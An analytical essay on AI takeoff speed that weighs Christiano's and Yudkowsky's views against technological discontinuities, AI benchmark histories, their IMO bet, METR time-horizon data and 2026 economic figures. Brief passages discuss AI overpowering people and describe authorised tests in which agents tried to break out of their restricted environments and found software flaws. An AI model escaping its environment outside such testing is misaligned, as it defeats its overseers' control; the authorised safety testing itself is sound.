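The growth model behind these estimates assumes that AI software improves smoothly. A large, sudden improvement could carry AI through most of the second interval whatever the value of r. Christiano thinks such a jump is unlikely, because people usually build and use something slightly worse first. His claim can be tested against the history of past technologies and of AI itself.

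### Jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures a jump by how many years ahead of trend it was. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new machine now raises it to 800. At the earlier rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years.

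The researchers called a jump "large" if it brought at least a century of progress at once, and "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departed from it. They examined 38 trends in about 21 areas and found 88 jumps of more than ten years. Only 14 of these were both large and robust. They occurred in 12 of the trends, and ten events caused them, which Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes one by one:

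| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
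| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | Explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor (1987) | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Large jumps do happen, but the share of trends that had one (32%) is too high to use as a base rate because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* says that someone first had to suggest a technology, which then had to pass a quick check before anyone collected data. It also reports big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and guesses that about four of those 12 (8% of the 50) would pass AI Impacts' test for large and robust jumps, though it says even 8% may be too high.

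The frequency of jumps depends heavily on what is measured. Sixteen of the 38 trends tracked features of products, such as the size of a ship, and averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Six trends measured something close to a product's purpose, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day, and these had two jumps in total, neither large. This fits Christiano's reply about chimpanzees and humans, that the qualities people try hardest to improve change more steadily than the rest. But six trends are very few, and Grace lists the effect of effort on jumps as a question still to be studied.

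Several of the ten jumps also had less practical effect than their size suggests. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high but could hit nothing smaller than a city. Even nuclear weapons, the clearest case of a jump that mattered, may not have been cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same destruction.

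Thresholds explain some of the jumps, and these cases fit Christiano's view less well. Aeroplanes became faster year by year, but they could not affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When Alcock and Brown did this in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Missiles produced a similar jump, because an unpowered projectile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean. In both cases slightly worse versions came first, but they did not improve the speed record for crossing an ocean.

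Grace points out that someone watching rocket speeds could have predicted the missile jump. Tracking AI progress in the same way would help people prepare only if they knew which threshold to watch.

The size of a jump also depends on the curve one expects. AI Impacts usually extended past trends as straight lines or exponentials. Warships had been growing hyperbolically, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve, instead of 400. Christiano expects hyperbolic growth in world output, so a year of growth that most economists would see as a break from the trend might fit the trend he expects.

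Counting in years causes a bigger problem when we apply the study to AI. In the earlier illustration, superintelligence needs 10,000 times the effective compute of par-human STEM AI, and effective compute grows tenfold a year. A jump worth four years of progress would then cross the whole second interval, but AI Impacts would not count it because its minimum is ten years. The rarity of hundred-year jumps is therefore weak evidence about the chance of a jump big enough to matter here.

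Jumps also tend to come with lasting changes of pace. In 15 of the 38 trends the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace calls this link a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect more fast progress rather than a return to the earlier trend.

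### Precedents in world output

Christiano's own test compares doublings of world output, so Kokotajlo searched historical estimates for doublings that began before output had ever doubled within a period four times as long. He found two. Output doubled in the thousand years after 4000 BC, but had never before doubled within 4,000 years. It also doubled in the 6,000 years from 10,000 to 4000 BC, apparently without having doubled within any earlier 24,000-year period. The second case coincides with the start of farming, but the records for it are very sparse.

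The Industrial Revolution is not on the list because, although it was fast, slower doublings preceded it. Christiano had meant his threshold to be faster than anything in history. When he learned of the two cases, he accepted that he had been wrong, though he doubted the ancient figures. If the estimates are right, growth has followed a curve of the same shape as a fast takeoff by his definition, but never at a similar speed.

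### How long AI took to pass people

A short second interval would be less surprising if AI usually went quickly from the level of ordinary people to that of the best. *Where the falling Einstein meets the rising mouse* describes how its writer found an argument for such rapid progress very convincing until he saw the history of chess programs, which improved gradually for about fifty years.

Chess programs took 49 years to cross the range of human performance. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates beginner-level play to 1957. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but no program's rating passed the highest human rating until 2006. Draughts programs took about 38 years, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*.

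*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) finds that Go programs took more than 30 years to cross that range. They were already better than beginners by 1987 and became superhuman in 2017. People often remember Go as much quicker, and the defender of *The Problem* counted about eight years. For the video game StarCraft, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives about 21 years from beginner to strong professional.

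Progress was faster in sorting photographs. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) estimates that programs took three years to go from an untrained person's accuracy to a trained person's. Image recognition doesn't always improve this quickly. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* reports that programs for diagnosing diabetic eye disease took about ten years to reach expert level, even though they started just below it.

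These histories make it unlikely that the human range is narrow for every task. They are weaker evidence about the second interval, which begins when AI already matches a productive scientist, near the top of the range. Go programs crossed the upper part of the range quickly. The best programs of 2012 played like strong amateurs, and five years later AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player in the world.

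Progress beyond the human level varied even more. The best chess program's rating rose from 2902 in 2006 to 3558 in 2020, or about 47 points a year. In October 2017 DeepMind presented a Go program that won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten the champion in May. That is a gain of about 360 points in five months by the usual rating formula. Games between related programs tend to exaggerate such gaps, but hardly enough to explain the whole difference between the chess and Go rates. All of these cases predate 2021, and most involved far fewer people and chips than AI companies now use.

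### AlphaGo

*Discontinuous Progress* quotes a list of research projects in which AI Impacts named Go as a particularly important possible jump to check, but Go is not among its completed case studies. The fullest numerical argument about Go is in a September 2021 transcript of Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussing how to forecast advanced AI.

Yudkowsky sees AlphaGo as the kind of event that Christiano's view should have ruled out. Going from the level of a good amateur to that of the best professionals in four years seemed like an enormous leap to him, and he doubted that the earlier programs were as good as their amateur ranks implied.

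Christiano answered that AlphaGo was roughly on trend. Go programs had improved by about one "stone" (a step in strength between amateur ranks) a year from 1980 to 2015. The first published version of AlphaGo was four or five stones better than the programs of four years earlier, and faster hardware accounted for about one of those stones. That version was also within one or two stones of the best humans, so beating them did not take a large further improvement.

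AlphaGo's successors were harder to reconcile with the trend. Christiano first estimated that the strongest of them, which he called AlphaZero, was five or six years ahead of it. He then redid the calculation with Elo ratings, the points system used in chess. AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate of about 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, which put AlphaZero 11 years ahead. Adjusting for better hardware and inflated self-play ratings lowered this to between seven and nine years, but his final best guess was "probably 10 years ahead".

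A ten-year jump is the smallest that AI Impacts counts, so AlphaGo's would be modest by historical standards, though huge by the standards of takeoff. Christiano agreed that if AI's ability to improve AI developed as AlphaZero did, it would happen extremely fast, but he disputes that AI research will resemble Go.

His reason, again, is that very little money had gone into playing Go before DeepMind arrived. This is broadly right but slightly overstated. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, growing numbers of programmers had worked on the problem full time since about 1990, increasingly in teams. Progress in a field can still jump when a much richer organisation enters it, even after specialists have worked on it for 25 years.

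Yudkowsky argued that someone looking back at a surprise can usually find a measure that makes it look predictable. Christiano could reply that his graph of Go progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. Yudkowsky guessed that chess progress had also jumped, first with Deep Blue and again with DeepMind's programs, though he said he had no strong opinion. AI Impacts found no jump in chess ratings more than ten years ahead of trend between 1984 and 2018. The most noticeable departure, in 2008, was only about four years ahead.

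Yudkowsky also doubted that investors would smooth out the arrival of powerful AI. He said that financial markets have far more participants than the AI industry, yet they had just reacted late to trouble at the Chinese firm Evergrande, which he had read about weeks before. Christiano noted that the wider market had fallen only 1.5% between Friday's close and Tuesday's opening, after drifting down 2.5% in the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky said he had meant the larger swings close to Evergrande.

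By the end of the exchange, their disagreement was clearer. Yudkowsky thinks of advanced AI as an innovation, like the first aeroplane or atomic bomb, while Christiano thinks of it as an industry, like semiconductors. Christiano argues that innovations start out small and weak, and become more like industries as they grow important enough to attract money (Christiano and colleagues). He considers the atomic bomb the outer limit of what is plausible, and notes that the country that built it already accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending. Yudkowsky replied that he expects AI to be different from earlier technologies, which is why it worries him more than they do. If he is right, counting past jumps could not settle the disagreement, and the two would need a prediction about AI itself.

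### The search for a bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky spent part of late 2021 looking for a prediction on which they disagreed. Christiano was tired of hearing that events such as AlphaGo had counted against his view, and he wanted predictions made in advance. Yudkowsky said it would be very hard to find an event that he thought was 75% likely within five years and Christiano thought was only 25% likely.

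Yudkowsky first proposed betting on three outcomes he considered more likely under Christiano's view than his own: ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, $10 trillion spent on training one model, and world output doubling in four years before the world ends. Christiano did not expect the first, and expected the second only after the dangerous period. Christiano was willing to bet on rapid growth, but Yudkowsky could win that bet only when the world was so close to ending that four more years of growth had become impossible, which would leave him little time to use the winnings.

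They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. A gold medal usually requires full solutions to five of the six problems, though four are enough in some years. Christiano initially gave AI less than a 4% chance of a gold by the end of 2025. He then read ten recent contests and found two where he could imagine an AI winning gold and four more where it looked difficult but possible, so he doubled his estimate. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records final forecasts of 8% for him and at least 16% for Yudkowsky, so both thought a gold medal unlikely.

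AI reached the silver-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad in July 2024. *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* notes that OpenAI announced a gold on 19 July 2025. An earlier statement, apparently by Christiano, on the page of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* set the standard for conceding: a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July had fully solved enough of the 2025 problems. The market resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result.

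Yudkowsky had given the gold a 16% chance and Christiano had given it 8%, so the result doubles the odds that Yudkowsky is the better guide. A reader who had thought the two equally reliable would now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. A reader who had given him a 20% chance of being the better guide would raise that to 33%. If there had been no gold, the odds would have moved towards Christiano by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1.

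Even a factor of two is probably too large, because the forecasts were only loosely tied to the two views of takeoff. Each man had thought about the Olympiad for a few hours at most. One commenter suggested that a factor of 1.05 was more reasonable, and Christiano largely agreed that observers need not change their views much. He had also explained beforehand why the bet was weak evidence about whether progress is smooth. On his theory, jumps happen in fields like machine theorem proving, where there was almost no trend to extend, few people had invested, and the skill had little economic value.

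He was less cautious about how he would update his own beliefs. He wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort matters more than steady growth in model size. It might also raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. By the time the result arrived, he had already moved to 40–50% on fast takeoff because of AI revenue, so the planned increase no longer applied straightforwardly.

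The bet tested how fast AI would improve at mathematics more than whether a weaker system would come first. Christiano was wrong about the speed, but a weaker system did come first, by a year, as his theory predicts. He had said in advance that a silver or bronze medal would not surprise him.

### One test and the average of many

In 2026 a single test and a broad index moved very differently. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation's "ARC-AGI-3" (March 2026, revised in April) reported that the best AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, according to the foundation's "OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3".

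That last figure comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles, and is the one to compare with other models' scores. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. Changing only the software around the model raised its score by 37 points.

Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been less abrupt. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8, GPT-5 (August 2025) 150, and Astra 167. In "AI capabilities progress has sped up", Epoch AI finds that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. From GPT-5 to Astra, the rate was about 16 points a year. Growth therefore sped up in 2024 without a sudden jump in the score, and its rate has been nearly constant since. Cunningham and colleagues use 4.5 points per doubling of effective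 compute. At that ratio, 15 points a year corresponds to effective compute growing about tenfold a year, the rate that Genewein and colleagues estimated.

Both patterns can come from the same steady improvement. Suppose that a model's odds of solving a problem depend on the gap between its ability and the problem's difficulty, and that its ability rises by the same amount every month. Take 21 tests with evenly spaced difficulties, and let each month's progress multiply the odds on every test by 2.7. The test in the middle of the range then compares with the average as follows:

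| Month | Score on the middle test | Average of all 21 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 26% |
| 2 | 5% | 36% |
| 4 | 27% | 45% |
| 6 | 73% | 55% |
| 8 | 95% | 64% |

The middle test seems impossible at first, then AI solves it within a few months. The average score across all the tests rises by about five points every month, because at any time AI is improving quickly on some tests while others are already solved or still out of reach.

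ARC-AGI-3 fits this picture surprisingly well. Treating the scores as chances of success gives odds of about 1 to 200 in March, 3 to 7 in July and 5 to 3 in September. The odds roughly tripled each month in both periods. These figures don't require a sudden change in underlying ability, though three scores from two companies' models can't establish a trend, and a score near zero is a poor starting point for measuring growth.

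Yudkowsky can therefore accept the smooth index and still expect a shock. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates his point with a hypothetical AI whose IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper, but the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. Historians later find the right measure and conclude that progress was gradual throughout.

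Christiano's forecast is about how useful AI is across the economy, which is closer to an average over many tasks. Yudkowsky's is about the abilities that would let AI improve itself or overpower people. One of those abilities can go from negligible to decisive while an index stays smooth, so the Epoch index is weak evidence against a fast takeoff. ARC-AGI-3 is weak evidence for a fast takeoff, because solving puzzles is not one of those abilities.

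AI research is the ability that matters most for the second interval. Because it combines many skills, it should improve more smoothly than performance on a single test, unless every skill has to work at once. An AI that completes each step of a ten-step project with 80% reliability finishes the whole project 11% of the time. At 95% reliability per step it finishes 60% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 90% of the time. An AI working alone could therefore go from nearly useless to dependable while each of its skills improved only a little.

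People can prevent that jump by doing the steps that AI gets wrong. An AI that handles eight steps out of ten is useful to a researcher who can do the other two, and OpenAI's researchers were already working this way in 2026. AI's effect on research then grows before AI can work alone, as Christiano expects. The jump is still possible where people can't see which step failed, or where checking the work takes as long as doing it.

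## From GPT-4 to the end of 2026

By December 2026, the first interval had lasted three years and nine months. It had probably not ended, because nobody had publicly demonstrated a system that meets Bensinger's full definition of par-human STEM AI, though AI companies have stronger systems that they have not released. Since GPT-4, the length of tasks that AI can complete has grown several hundredfold, while the world economy has kept growing at a little over 3% a year.

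### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon because it was unclear what scores on ordinary tests meant for real work. The time horizon is the task length at which an AI agent has a 50% chance of success. METR describes its current method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results to estimate the agent's chance of success at any task length.

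The result measures the difficulty of the tasks AI can do, which it usually finishes several times faster than a person would. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. In METR's tests on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

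| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview, the horizon grew at least 274-fold in three years. That is about eight doublings, or one every four and a half months.

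The figures depend on which tasks METR uses. In January METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error, which were wide.

METR's tasks then became too easy for the strongest models. To estimate a model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. When a model passes nearly every task, the estimate depends mostly on the shape of the fitted curve. In March METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its fitting method, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed those of early models less. Since May, METR has warned that any horizon estimate above 16 hours is unreliable.

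On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and others that it estimates would take people far longer. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish about a week's work on the new tasks, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information.

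### How fast the horizon grows

Estimates of the doubling time differ by more than a factor of two, mainly because they cover different years. The last column shows how long AI would take at each rate to go from a week of work (40 hours) to a year of work (2,000 hours).

| Basis | Doubling time | Growth per year | From a week's work to a year's |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× | 36 months |
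| METR, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× | 24 months |
| The November update, as Faisal reports it | 3.6 months | 10× | 20 months |
| METR, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17× | 17 months |

The 89-day doubling time is probably too short, because it comes from January's estimates, before METR's correction lowered the horizons of the newest models. The increase from GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes to GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a week implies a doubling every 4.4 months, close to METR's estimate for models since 2023.

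A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, argues that the time horizon will not keep growing at its recent pace of about tenfold a year. Before 2024 it grew only about threefold a year. The post links the faster growth to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Developers could quickly multiply their spending on reinforcement learning while it was a small part of their computing budgets. Once it makes up a large share, that spending can grow only as fast as the whole budget, so the post predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. If the 3.6-month figure is right, progress had not clearly slowed by November.

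### Less impressive at 80%

A researcher who delegates a task usually wants better than an even chance of success. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours. A logistic curve that passes through 50% at 16 hours and 80% at four hours has a simple property: each time the task gets twice as long, the odds of success halve. This gives the following lengths for other success rates:

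| Success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 90% | 1.8 hours |
| 95% | 51 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes |

The lower rows are extrapolations. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon accurately would take many more very short tasks. It expects horizons at high success rates to follow the same trend as the others. The UK AI Security Institute, in "How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?" (May 2026), estimated that the 80% horizon doubles every 4.2 months, about as fast as the 50% horizon.

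METR's tasks are also cleaner than ordinary work. Each has clear instructions and an automatic test of success, and needs no knowledge of earlier conversations or a particular company's code. METR found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks at Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its Capabilities Index.

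OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on real research work. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives the success rates OpenAI announced in November. The last two rows below come from fitting the same kind of curve to each pair of rates, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths.

| | March 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
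|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Fitted 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Fitted 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this rough calculation, the length of task AI could complete 50% of the time more than doubled in about seven months, while the length it could complete 80% of the time barely grew. The 80% figures are less reliable because they lie far below the task lengths in the data.

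Naam reaches a similar figure at OpenAI, 16 minutes after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. He calculates that estimates based on METR's tests are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. METR's timings come from people new to a project, who may take up to ten times as long as someone who knows it well. Correcting for the full factor of ten would still leave the estimates three or four times too long.

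Naam also finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. This evidence is weaker than his evidence on the size of the gap because, as OpenAI warns, its staff may have changed the tasks they give to agents as the agents improved. If researchers give a better agent harder work, its success rate can stay flat while its ability rises.

### Do current systems meet Bensinger's definition?

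Bensinger's definition covers new ideas, physical experiments, applied theory and the design of technology, so a system could be superhuman at one of these and still not meet the definition.

The evidence that AI can have new ideas is strongest in mathematics. In July 2025 the best AI model solved about 5% of FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of research-level problems. QbitAI reported in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of the set and then the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI had corrected the set between these two results, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, but the corrections could hardly explain such a large rise. The score shows that AI can do research-level mathematics, but not that it has original ideas, because the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers.

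OpenAI offered evidence of original results on 6 October, when it published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A Lean proof is very strong evidence that the argument is valid, but someone must still confirm that the formal statement matches the intended one. OpenAI said the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. One manuscript claims to prove the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, for a special class of geometric objects. The Next Web reported that this proof did not follow the standard procedure. Mathematicians will need time to judge how many of the 722 results matter.

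More striking claims come from mathematics. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says that AI helped settle a problem that had defeated mathematicians for 87 years. The blogger Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, mentions a claimed Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics, made with the help of Anthropic's Claude. The proof still needs independent confirmation. Even if it holds, it is not the kind of science Bensinger had in mind, which requires understanding the physical world, because mathematics can be done without a laboratory.

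There is less evidence from experimental science. On 23 September Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen then said that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, as *The New York Times* reported in "Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?". Claude may still have added something useful, but the dispute is about how much of the discovery was new and how much came from the group's findings.

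The one randomised trial of AI help in a biology laboratory provides little evidence about this clause. It tested whether mid-2025 models helped novices, so it could not show how much 2026 models would help a trained scientist. People also handled the equipment in the trial, whereas Bensinger's definition requires the AI to operate it. The enzyme work did not test that either.

Computer security offers a better example of AI finding something new outside a test. In the autumn OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws. One was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in February without realising that it was a security problem, but had not released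 the fixed version. The discovery was useful, and others could check it quickly. But an agent can try an attack on software thousands of times without waiting for a physical process.

Current systems fall short most clearly on whole research projects. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished conference papers. Agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both resulting studies. A second attempt at one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same result. Two projects are a small sample, and both companies have since released stronger models.

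METR's November update found a similar weakness in newer models. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at judging the quality of philosophical arguments. Such work is hard to train for because success is hard to check automatically. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote "AI as Normal Technology", said the result did not surprise him.

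OpenAI's researchers likewise say that people had most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Staff working on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas. Some working on the first stage of training said they had developed some solutions with AI, and one said an agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought he was still better than AI at telling which ideas deserve attention but was not at all sure this would last.

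On the public evidence, AI has produced original results in mathematics and in finding software flaws. Nobody has shown it choosing a worthwhile question in an experimental science, running the experiments and producing work that other scientists accept. Under the definition that includes physical equipment, the first interval could continue for years even if AI soon matches scientists at everything they do on a computer.

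### World output and AI revenue

Christiano's test for a soft takeoff requires world output to double in four years, which takes average growth of 19% a year. The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund puts growth at 3.5% in 2025 and expects 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. Growth averaged 3.5% over 2024 and 2025, so on these forecasts output would rise by about 14% in the four years to the end of 2027.

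A four-year doubling therefore had not begun in any visible way by the end of 2026. It could still include some slow years, if later growth were fast enough to make up for them. Suppose the forecast for 2027 is right. The table shows how fast the economy would then have to grow for output to have doubled over the four years ending on each date:

| Doubling complete by the end of | Growth needed from 2028 onwards |
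|---|---|
| 2028 | 81% in one year |
| 2029 | 37% a year for two years |
| 2030 | 25% a year for three years |
| 2031 | 19% a year for four years |

Growth of 81% in 2028 would itself be explosive. A recognisably soft takeoff therefore can't finish its four-year doubling much before 2030. If AI doubled output within a single year before then, the takeoff would almost certainly count as fast.

So far AI has raised output mainly because companies are spending money to build it. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up from $410 billion, according to a count that Tom's Hardware reported. The increase equals roughly 0.3% of world output. The IMF credits AI investment with offsetting much of the damage from high oil prices. But building a data centre adds to output whether or not its AI ever makes anyone more productive. Business Standard's *Global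 economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (2026) quotes the IMF as saying that faster productivity growth "remains to be seen".

The spending is also concentrated in a few places. Taiwan and South Korea supply almost two-thirds of the additional trade in computing hardware. 32 countries account for 95% of world growth, down from 54 in April. The IMF links this drop partly to AI.

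AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than the economy. OpenAI's rose from $6 billion a year in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025. In September 2026, Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion ("OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B"). Reuters reported that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Their combined revenue was running at about $135 billion a year, or little more than 0.1% of world output.

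If their combined revenue kept growing 3.5-fold a year, roughly the recent pace, it would pass $1 trillion in spring 2028 and $10 trillion in early 2030. Revenue on that scale before superintelligence would match Christiano's prediction. But in his simple model of AI and human output, a takeoff counts as slow only if AI output grows less than about 3.2-fold a year, so 3.5-fold growth is very close to the boundary. The estimate is crude, because revenue is not the same as output and few industries keep tripling each year once they are large.

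Firms are adopting AI more gradually. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in "Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future" (August 2026) that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same Census Bureau question. At that pace, half of all firms would use AI by about 2031. Large companies are moving faster. In "The state of AI in 2026", McKinsey found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year before. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

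The effect is also smaller for finished products than for individual tasks. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, "AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?", September 2026). Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, since somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it.

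AI may already be affecting jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The paper's title, "No Widespread Displacement", fairly describes the wider labour market.

### Two readings of the record

Christiano's critics can point out that AI has advanced much faster than the economy. From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, the 50% time horizon grew roughly 700-fold while world output grew by about 12%. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he expected ordinary growth until the end, and growth has been ordinary. He imagined a $100 billion AI companion industry in 2031, and two companies now earn more than that combined without having changed the world's growth rate.

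Supporters of soft takeoff can answer that useful AI arrived early and in steps. Coding assistants, for example, have improved gradually, as Christiano predicted in 2021. Investors have also put hundreds of billions of dollars into systems that cannot yet do a scientist's job, and his argument relies on this kind of competition.

Most of the record fits both views, because neither side expected explosive growth while AI was this weak. They differ on what happens between now and superintelligence. Christiano's 2021 forecasts included AI revenue in the trillions and a year of 10% world economic growth before any catastrophe, and neither has happened yet. There is time for both if superintelligence is five years away, but almost certainly not if it arrives in 2027.

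In November 2026 a report on Anthropic persuaded many researchers that a fast takeoff was more likely than they had thought. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) says that METR spent 11 weeks inside the company and found that Anthropic's scores on a version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8). Rodriguez says METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of its own AI explains about 80% of the speed-up.

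This estimate is hard for outsiders to assess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think that faster growth in spending and other inputs may explain much of the acceleration, and part of it came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. Anthropic's staff said that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. OpenAI's researchers answered a different question, and their answers suggest a smaller gain. The median respondent would have given up 40% of the team to keep their AI agents for three months, which suggests that the agents make the other 60% about 1.7 times as productive.

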